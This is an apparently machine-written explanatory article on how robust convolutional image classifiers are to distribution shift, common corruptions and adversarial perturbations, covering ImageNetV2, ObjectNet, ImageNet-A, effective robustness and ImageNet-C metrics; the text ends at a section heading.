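# Robustness of convolutional neural networks to distribution shift and perturbation

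## What is a convolutional network, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model, used mostly for images, whose layers slide small learned filters over the input, with the same weights at every position. Researchers trained early versions in the late 1980s to read handwriting, and CNNs became the standard tool of computer vision during the 2010s. In image classification, the network assigns each picture one label from a fixed list.

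Robustness is roughly how well a network's labels stay correct when the pictures change. The pictures may come from another camera or country, be degraded by fog or compression, or be altered on purpose by amounts too small to see. Researchers do not agree on a more precise definition. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) found the concept ill-defined across the subfields that use it, with adversarial and natural robustness as the two main branches. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) complained that "robustness" had often come to mean only the adversarial kind. Stating which changes count, and who or what chooses them, removes much of the confusion.

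### From pixels to class scores

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Software usually divides them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, comes to 150,528 numbers.

A filter is a small block of weights. At each position, the convolutional layer multiplies every weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products. For example, a greyscale patch with four identical rows of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 10 shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background. A 3 × 3 filter whose rows are each −1, 0, 1 gives 3 × (10 − 10) = 0 over the first three columns. Moving the filter right one column at a time gives 3 × (50 − 10) = 120, then 120 again, then 3 × (10 − 50) = −120. So the output is large and positive where dark turns to light from left to right, and negative where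 light turns to dark. Moving the filter down a row gives the same four numbers, and the resulting 2 × 4 grid is called a feature map, or channel.

The network then applies a simple non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of the map becomes 0, 120, 120, 0. Without a non-linear function, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear function. Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 120, 120 in each row. A layer can also shrink its output by moving the filter more than one pixel at a time. This distance is called the stride, and a stride of 2 halves both width and height.

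The weights in this example were set by hand, but a real CNN gets its weights from training. A training algorithm measures how wrong the network's current outputs are on labelled images (the loss), calculates how the loss depends on each weight, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats these steps many thousands of times.

Sharing weights across positions greatly reduces the number of weights. It also makes the network's response in the feature map move when a pattern in the image moves, a property called translation equivariance. With a stride of 2, this property is exact only for shifts by an even number of pixels. The design also assumes locality, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) describes as the notion that neighbouring pixels are more related than distant ones. An output value's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it.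 This field is 3 pixels wide after one 3 × 3 layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, and strides and pooling make it grow faster. Early layers can therefore respond only to small patterns, while later layers can respond to larger arrangements.

Normalisation layers and residual connections make deep stacks of layers trainable. A normalisation layer keeps the values inside the network in a steady range. Batch normalisation, the most common type in CNNs, rescales each channel to mean zero and variance one over the batch of images during training, then applies a learned scale and offset. Once the network is trained, the layer usually rescales new inputs using averages saved from the training images. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the residual connection, which adds a block's input to the output of its layers, y = F(x) + x, so those layers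 have to learn only the difference F. If changing the input doesn't help, training can push F towards zero so that the block passes its input through.

In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network by He and colleagues, the first layer runs 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels over the image with stride 2. Pooling then reduces the resulting maps to 56 × 56. Four groups of residual blocks shrink the maps to 7 × 7 and increase the number of channels to 2,048. The network then averages each channel to a single number. A final fully connected layer, in which every input has its own weight for every output, turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 class scores. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the class with the highest number is the predicted label.

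### The datasets and networks that recur

Most of the evidence on robustness comes from two image datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. ImageNet dates from 2009. Its usual form is ImageNet-1k, a subset created in 2012 for a yearly recognition contest, with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, researchers typically report accuracy on the validation set. "ImageNet" alone means this subset. Researchers use a larger version, with about 14 million images and 21,841 classes, for pre-training, a first round of training before the one on the task itself. CIFAR-10 is far smaller, with ten classes, 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 × 32 pixels. Researchers usually use it for experiments that would take too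 much computation on ImageNet.

Five CNNs, or families of them, come up often. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won the 2012 contest with AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports that non-saturating units and fast code for graphics processors sped up training of what was then a very large network.

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) replaced large filters with stacks of 3 × 3 filters. Three 3 × 3 layers have the same receptive field as one 7 × 7 layer, but they apply three ReLUs instead of one and, with C input and output channels per layer, need 27C² weights instead of 49C². VGG-16, the version with 16 layers of weights, is still very large because about 103 million of its parameters (the learned numbers, nearly all of them weights) are in the first fully connected layer.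 ResNet-50 is deeper but has less than a fifth as many parameters, because it averages each channel over all positions before the classifier and so doesn't need such a layer.

ResNets were at first made larger by adding layers. In *Wide Residual Networks*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) instead used fewer layers and multiplied the number of channels in the residual blocks by a widening factor. WRN-28-10, the WideResNet that appears most often, has 28 convolutional layers and a widening factor of 10.

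*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other by attention, a weighted sum whose weights depend on the patches' contents. Apart from the division into patches, almost nothing in the architecture encodes which patches are neighbours, so the model has to learn spatial relations from data.

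Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) developed ConvNeXt in response to that design. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, they started from a ResNet and adopted features of transformers one at a time, while keeping every layer convolutional. The first layer divides the image into separate 4 × 4 patches. Later filters are 7 × 7, and each processes a single channel. GELU, a smoother function, replaces ReLU and is used less often. Layer normalisation, which needs no statistics from other images, replaces batch normalisation.

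| Network | Year | Parameters | First layer | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 60 million | 11 × 11, stride 4 | *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 138 million | 3 × 3, stride 1 | Simonyan and Zisserman |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 25.6 million | 7 × 7, stride 2 | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |
| WRN-28-10 | 2016 | 36.5 million | 3 × 3, stride 1 | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |
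| ConvNeXt | 2022 | 29 to 350 million | 4 × 4, stride 4 | Liu and colleagues |

### What can change

Let p(x, y) be the distribution that produced the training images x and their labels y, and q(x, y) the distribution that produces the data the network receives in use. Distribution shift means that p and q differ. Each distribution factors in two ways, for example p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The textbook forms of shift each change one factor and keep the other factor in that product fixed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives these forms as formulas.

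Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the labelling rule stays the same (q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x)). This happens when a network trained on daylight photographs is used at night. Under label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before (q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)). This happens when a skin-lesion classifier is moved from a general practice to a cancer clinic. Under concept shift, the distribution of images stays the same but the correct labels change (q(x) = p(x), but q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x)). This happens when a new team of annotators uses the label "notebook" for what the old team called "laptop".

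These are idealisations, and concept shift is the one that fits images least well. Its definition compares the labels that the same x would receive under p and q, but two collections of photographs hardly ever contain the same x. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) treats the usual definition as ill-defined in this case. It instead uses optimal transport to pair images from the two collections, then compares labels within the pairs.

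A common corruption is a visible degradation of an image that isn't designed to fool the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich group fifteen of them under noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. As long as the object remains recognisable, a corruption is a covariate shift. It is convenient to study because a program can apply it to any labelled image. An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ computed for a particular image and model to make the model's answer wrong. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) observe that such perturbations take little compute to find but rarely occur by chance, and that the word "attack" need not imply intent.

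All of these can be placed on a scale from typical to worst-case change. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) treats distribution shifts and small adversarial perturbations as very different points on one spectrum, and other papers define points in between. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) defined semi-random noise as the worst change within a randomly chosen subspace of possible changes. This is close to random noise when the subspace has one dimension, and it is the full worst case when the subspace includes every dimension. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) instead uses a tolerance ρ, the share of allowed perturbations on which the model may fail, so a smaller ρ is stricter. The scale orders changes by how they arise rather than by their size, so a snowstorm sits near the typical end even though it alters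 an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does.

### Measuring it

Comparing worst cases requires a limit on the size of δ, measured by a norm, which is a measure of length. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²). *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a survey, lists both among the usual choices, along with l0, which counts how many values change. A threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the chosen norm, where ε is the perturbation budget. With an l∞ budget of 4/255, every colour value in the image can change by up to four of its 255 brightness steps.

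A robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε, because budgets in different norms are not interchangeable. On a 224 × 224 image, changing every value by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an l2 length of about 6.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, an l2 budget of 0.5 permits a change of roughly 2.3 brightness steps to all 3,072 values, or 127 steps to just one.

For a classifier f, clean accuracy is the probability that it labels an unmodified image correctly:

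P[ f(x) = y ]

Robust accuracy is the probability that it does so under every allowed change:

P[ f(x + δ) = y for all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Brau and colleagues define the same quantity using two conditions. They call f ε-robust at x if every input within distance ε of x receives the same label as x, and they count an image only if f is ε-robust there and classifies it correctly. Correctness is required because a network that labels every image "dog" is ε-robust everywhere but nearly useless. At ε = 0, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, and it never increases as ε grows.

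Robustness to corruptions is usually measured as an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich average the accuracy on corrupted images, P[ f(c(x)) = y ], over the corruptions c. They define adversarial robustness as the minimum over δ of P[ f(x + δ) = y ], which, read literally, applies the same δ to every image. The definition above, which is the one in general use, is stricter because it lets the attacker choose a new δ for each image.

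Averages are easy to estimate by sampling, but robust accuracy is not, because there are far too many allowed changes to try them all. An attack, which is a search for a harmful δ, gives an upper estimate of robust accuracy because it may miss some harmful changes. Certified accuracy, the share of images proven to be classified correctly under every allowed change, gives a lower bound.

### Robust in one sense and not in another

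If a network labels an image correctly under 99.9% of the changes within the budget, its average accuracy over random changes to that image is 0.999, while its robust accuracy is zero because at least one allowed change causes an error.

The edge filter from earlier shows the gap between random and chosen changes. Suppose every pixel changes by one brightness step. If the directions are random, the changes largely cancel, and the filter's sum typically moves by about √6, or 2.4. Someone who knows the filter can lower the left column and raise the right one, which moves the sum by 6. With 10,000 weights of the same size instead of six, random changes move the sum by about 100 and chosen changes move it by 10,000. A network is not one linear sum, so this is only an illustration, but it explains how a model can withstand random noise and still fail under a chosen change of the same size.

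Different threat models also cover different changes. Shifting the patch with the bright bar one pixel to the right changes two values in each row by 40 steps, ten times what an l∞ budget of 4/255 allows, though a person would barely notice. Robustness to small additive changes therefore doesn't by itself imply robustness to shifts and rotations, and *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites earlier work arguing that the two are orthogonal concepts. Robustness to small additive changes doesn't by itself imply robustness to distribution shift either. Robust accuracy covers only a small neighbourhood around each test image, and even a second photograph of the same dog, taken from a step to the left, will normally lie far outside it.

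## How much accuracy is lost on photographs from a new source?

The smallest change of source is a new test set built by the same method as the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, then ran classifiers from about a decade of research on both. All of them were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. On photographs deliberately chosen to differ from ImageNet, networks can lose 40 points or more.

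### The same recipe, a second time

CIFAR-10 came from Tiny Images, a larger collection of small web pictures. Recht and colleagues drew new images from that collection under the same keywords, and two of the researchers labelled them, as students had done for the originals. The resulting 2,000 images are known as CIFAR-10.1. For ImageNet, the researchers went back to the photo site Flickr and took pictures uploaded in roughly the same years. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those showing a given class, as the original workers had. The result, ImageNetV2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

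Some of the accuracies that Recht and colleagues measured, in per cent:

| Network | Dataset | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 |
| PyramidNet (best in the study) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
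| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best in the study) | ImageNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

WRN-28-10's 6.2-point drop in accuracy more than doubled its error rate, from 4.1% to 10.3%. Sampling error can't explain losses of this size, because the 95% margin of error on 10,000 images is at most about one point.

The obvious suspect was overfitting to the test set. Researchers had been comparing designs on the same test images for almost ten years and keeping whatever scored well, so part of the progress might have been luck with those particular images. In that case newer networks should have gained less on fresh images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, and straight lines fitted the results closely:

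CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, the second line predicts an accuracy of 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%, close to the measured 67.0%. Both slopes are above 1, so a network that scored one point higher on the old test set tended to score more than one point higher on the new one. This rules out the most worrying kind of overfitting, in which gains on the old test set don't carry over to new images. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount. They favored the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

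### How much of the drop comes from picking the images?

ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original validation set in difficulty, as measured by selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as showing its class. Candidate images were sampled so that the selection frequencies in each class matched those of the original images. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new images and 0.71 for the old.

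Two easier test sets were also drawn from the same candidates. On the set limited to images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop in accuracy was 3.2 points instead of 11.8. On the set made of the ten most-selected images in each class, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. Average accuracy therefore varied by about 14 points depending on which correctly labelled photographs of the same things, from the same website, were chosen.

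Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself was biased. Around ten workers looked at each image, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates had not and included many poor ones. A Flickr candidate picked by eight workers out of ten is therefore fairly likely to be a mediocre image whose frequency was overestimated, while an ImageNet image with the same result is more likely to be a good one whose frequency was underestimated. Matching on measured frequency thus pairs worse Flickr images with better ImageNet ones.

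In their simplified model of the process, with n workers per image, a fraction n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the intended distribution of quality and the rest follows the unfiltered pool's distribution, where α and β describe the spread of quality in that pool. As an illustration, ten workers and α = β = 2 give 10/14, so about 29% of the new test set would follow the unfiltered pool's distribution.

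Engstrom and colleagues then showed each image in both sets to 40 new workers. The selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new images were less clear than the old ones after all. Reweighting ImageNetV2 to match the original cut the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That estimate still contains some of the same bias, because selection frequencies are noisy even with 40 workers. Modeling this noise statistically reduced the estimated drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, so there was no longer evidence that newer networks gain more on new images, but there was still no sign of diminishing returns.

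In one check, they repeated the original matching with the original annotations but used five workers per image instead of ten. The accuracy gap grew from 12 points to 14, as the noise explanation predicts, which is good evidence for the correction. The 11.7-point drop is accurate for those particular 10,000 photographs, but it overstates the drop that a faithful re-collection would produce. That drop is probably nearer 4 points and may be lower, since the correction ignores the fact that some workers tick more boxes than others.

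The uncorrected drop still matters because human accuracy doesn't seem to fall in the same way. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which humans classified ImageNet and ImageNetV2 images about equally well.

### Photographs that are different on purpose

ImageNet photographs tend to show objects from typical angles in typical settings. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet* (2019), paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the background, object rotation and camera viewpoint chosen at random. ObjectNet has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113 classes, leading CNNs from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

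Odd angles and backgrounds alone don't explain the full loss of 40 to 45 points. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) criticizes the test for showing networks whole cluttered scenes when they had trained mostly on pictures of single objects. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022), feeding them only the part of the picture that contains the object improved performance by 20–30%. Taori and colleagues mention related doubts about ObjectNet's labels, but note that a substantial drop remains after accounting for them. Clutter is also a real distribution shift, one that a household robot would meet every day.

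To build the dataset ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and deleted every one that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. For dragonflies, this left 8,925 of 81,413 photographs. A second filter, which limited how often any one misclassification could appear, left 1,452, and they chose 80 of these by hand. The finished dataset has 7,500 images. They did not alter any pixels, so "adversarial" in the title refers only to how they selected the images.

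DenseNet-121, a CNN that was not used in the filtering, classifies about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary networks reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet images of the same 200 classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. Classifiers labelled one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel. The 2% accuracy shows that different CNNs share weaknesses, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed the easy pictures.

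Two further test sets show objects in other media. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketch-like images for all 1,000 classes. The workers who labelled ImageNet were told to avoid drawings and paintings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has seen few of either. Among the networks in Taori and colleagues' collection that were trained only on ImageNet, the best was a CNN that reached 57.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R.

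### Why old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Straight-line relationships like those for ImageNetV2 also appear on shifts other than re-collected test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on familiar data against that on shifted data. For 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, a straight line explained 99.5% of the variation (R² = 0.995). CNNs, transformers and much older methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers all fell on the same line. Training for longer, or on as little as 1% of the images, changed a model's accuracy but kept it on the line.

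These fits use accuracies transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve Φ. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a single point of accuracy is harder to gain.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose every image has a difficulty τ, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and every network has a skill s. The network labels an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Averaging over the images gives

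accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

A new test set changes μ and σ, which are the same for all networks, but not each network's s. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on the old and new test sets therefore puts all the networks on one straight line. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It does show that the line requires roughly the same images to be hard for all the networks.

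Measuring accuracy on new photographs normally requires labels, but the line also offers a way to predict it without them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that where networks' accuracies follow a line, the rate at which two networks agree follows nearly the same line. This rate can be measured without labels and then used to predict accuracy.

### Effective robustness

The line makes some claims of robustness look weaker. PNASNet loses 10.7 points on ImageNetV2 and AlexNet loses 12.5, but PNASNet is simply a more accurate network, and its smaller loss is about what the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore proposed measuring how far a network sits above the line:

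ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ and acc₂ are the accuracies of network f on the standard and shifted test sets. The function β predicts an ordinary network's shifted accuracy from its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet alone with no special attention to robustness. Before fitting, they put the accuracies on a logit scale, ln(a/(1 − a)), which has much the same effect as Φ⁻¹. They call ρ the effective robustness.

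EfficientNet-L2, a very large CNN whose training also used 300 million images from outside ImageNet, scores 88.3% on ImageNet. For that score, the line predicts a drop of 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, to 79.7%. The actual drop was 7.5 points, to 80.8%, so ρ = 80.8 − 79.7 = 1.1 points. An ordinary ResNet-50, which scores 76.1% on ImageNet, is slightly below the line, with ρ = −0.8 points.

A high ρ isn't enough to make a method worth using, because a method can raise ρ by lowering standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, τ, the change in shifted accuracy when the method is applied to a given network. (This τ is unrelated to image difficulty.) They tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a network on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours in a video. The networks had an average ρ of 6.7 points, but the average τ for ResNet-50s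 was −8.5. On average, the networks were more accurate on this test than their standard accuracy predicted, but the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were less accurate than the plain ResNet-50.

The study tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these models, 86 had been built or trained specifically for robustness, but most of them were only about as accurate on new photographs as their accuracy on the original ImageNet test set predicted. Robustness to artificial damage was also a poor predictor of robustness to new photographs. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial perturbations. The main exception was training on far more data, which usually helped a little and sometimes not at all.

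These methods did better on ImageNet-R, where some networks trained on extra data reached a ρ of up to 29.1 points. DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through a scrambled image-to-image network, reached 11.2 when combined with another augmentation method. DeepAugment did not produce similar gains on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A method that helps with paintings may not help with photographs of a chair lying on its side, so a claim of robustness to distribution shift should specify the shift.

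### When the line fails

On ImageNet-A the line bends sharply. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance (0.5%), while above ResNet-50 each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The line bends because ImageNet-A was filtered to keep only images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and these are hard mainly for networks no more accurate than ResNet-50.

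Random noise also weakens the linear relationship, but in a different way. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 test images, standard accuracy predicted noisy accuracy poorly, with an R² of 0.44. They used a theoretical model to suggest a reason. Natural images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others, while this noise varies equally in all of them. Two networks can respond differently to the directions in which images vary little and still have the same standard accuracy, but their accuracy on noisy images can differ. To test this, the researchers matched the noise's variation in each direction to that of CIFAR-10 images, and R² rose to 0.93.

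Accuracy on data from a new source can even fall as accuracy on the original source rises. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data can cause this when the images also contain many features irrelevant to the class. To fit a wrong label, a model has to rely on some of those irrelevant features, which does little harm to accuracy on data like the training set but can reduce it a lot when the features change. They prove a lower bound on the error for linear classifiers, and also observe the negative correlation between the two accuracies in experiments.

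### Hospitals and wildlife cameras

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained CNNs to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American sources, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH X-rays. A CNN trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from those sources, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without.

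The source of an X-ray helped predict pneumonia. A separate CNN identified which of the two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking the pooled X-rays by source alone gives an AUC of 0.86. When Zech and colleagues made pneumonia ten times as common at one source as at the other, the score on the pooled data was higher than with a balanced mix, but the score at Indiana was not. So the CNN was at least partly using the source to predict the disease, and testing it on more X-rays from the same two places would not have revealed this.

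WILDS, a collection of datasets built around shifts from real applications, includes a similar task. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a network decides whether a small patch of tissue contains breast cancer, and the test patches come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan their slides. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% on the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. Strong data augmentation reduced it, but starting from ImageNet weights didn't make accuracy on the familiar hospitals a better predictor of accuracy on the new one. For anyone choosing between two such networks, this is worse than a large but predictable drop, because the usual validation score can't be used to tell which one will fail. That requires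 labelled slides from the new hospital.

Wildlife cameras are an intermediate case. In iWildCam-WILDS, networks identify the species in photographs from automatic cameras, and the test cameras are in places absent from the training data, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. For networks trained from scratch, Miller and colleagues found only a loose relation between accuracy on familiar and on new cameras (R² = 0.54). Networks pre-trained on ImageNet were more accurate on both, and their results followed a different line more closely (R² = 0.88). Miller and colleagues suspect that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with unfamiliar camera angles. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly above, pre-trained networks stayed on the same line as the others, which is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it.

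### CNNs trained since 2025

The CNNs in most of these studies date from 2020 or earlier, and newer training methods have improved the results. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a family of image models trained without labels, including versions of ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXts learned by distillation, which means they were trained to reproduce the outputs of a larger network, in this case a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters trained on about 1.7 billion images. They have between 29 million and 198 million parameters, according to *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026).

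*DINOv3* compares distilled ConvNeXts with the original ConvNeXts by Liu and colleagues, which were pre-trained on the labels of the larger ImageNet. The distilled networks did significantly better on both ImageNet-R and ObjectNet at every size. Both groups have the same architecture, so the gain must come from the training.

It is harder to say how much of this is robustness to a new source. A collection of 1.7 billion images very probably contains many drawings, sculptures and untidy rooms, so ImageNet-R may no longer be a new source for a network trained on it. Taori and colleagues raised the same problem in 2020 about networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, since nobody outside the company knew how many of those were renditions.

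## How do noise, blur, weather and compression affect CNNs?

Noise, blur, weather and compression can halve the accuracy of a standard CNN. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured a ResNet-50's accuracy at 76.1% on clean ImageNet images and 39.2% on ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark of corrupted images. Some corruptions reduce accuracy far more than others, and a network that handles one kind well may still fail on another.

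### How ImageNet-C works

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running fifteen corruption programs over the ImageNet validation images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Most of the fifteen corruptions imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel value, as can happen in dim light. Shot noise arises because light comes in discrete particles, and impulse noise, a colour version of scattered black and white dots, can come from bit errors. The fog pattern is different for every image. Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train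 on the fifteen corruptions, and supply four others, including speckle noise and mud-like spatter, for tuning.

The same severity number can mean very different amounts of harm. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 56.5% of images wrong under brightness changes and 92.3% wrong under impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide every network's errors by AlexNet's. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of images that network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

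CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all fifteen corruptions. A lower mCE is better, and papers usually give it as a percentage, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100.

A network can get a low mCE just by being good at clean images. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

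Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's average error is about 70.9% and AlexNet's is 88.6%, so ResNet-50's corruption error is 70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80. On clean images, their errors are 23.9% and 43.5%, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1 = 1.04. ResNet-50 makes a fifth fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but the noise adds slightly more errors to ResNet-50's total than to AlexNet's.

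Dividing by AlexNet's errors doesn't solve every problem with the severity levels. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) warns that the same nominal level may affect models differently. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage at that level often hides the object.

### Did more accurate networks become more robust?

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied both measures to networks from AlexNet to ResNet-50, all trained on clean images only.

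| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, clean error nearly halved and mCE fell by about a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed. Rusak and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this. AlexNet's accuracy drops from 56.5% on clean images to 21.1% on ImageNet-C, a loss of 35 points, and ResNet-50 loses 37.

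That conclusion depends on measuring the drop in percentage points. AlexNet's clean accuracy was only 56.5%, so it had fewer points to lose, and heavy noise took away most of them. Measured by the share of clean accuracy retained, ResNet-50 is clearly more robust, keeping 52% to AlexNet's 37%. The stagnation also ended with ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet whose blocks contain many parallel paths. ResNeXt-50 has a relative mCE of 88.6, though its clean error is only one point lower than ResNet-50's, and the larger ResNeXt-101 has a relative mCE of 80.1.

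Results vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 62 for brightness and 79 for fog, but 132 for JPEG compression and 146 for elastic distortion, which stretches small regions of the image. ResNet-50 handles changes in lighting better than AlexNet does, but it handles some changes in fine detail worse.

### Learning one kind of noise and failing on another

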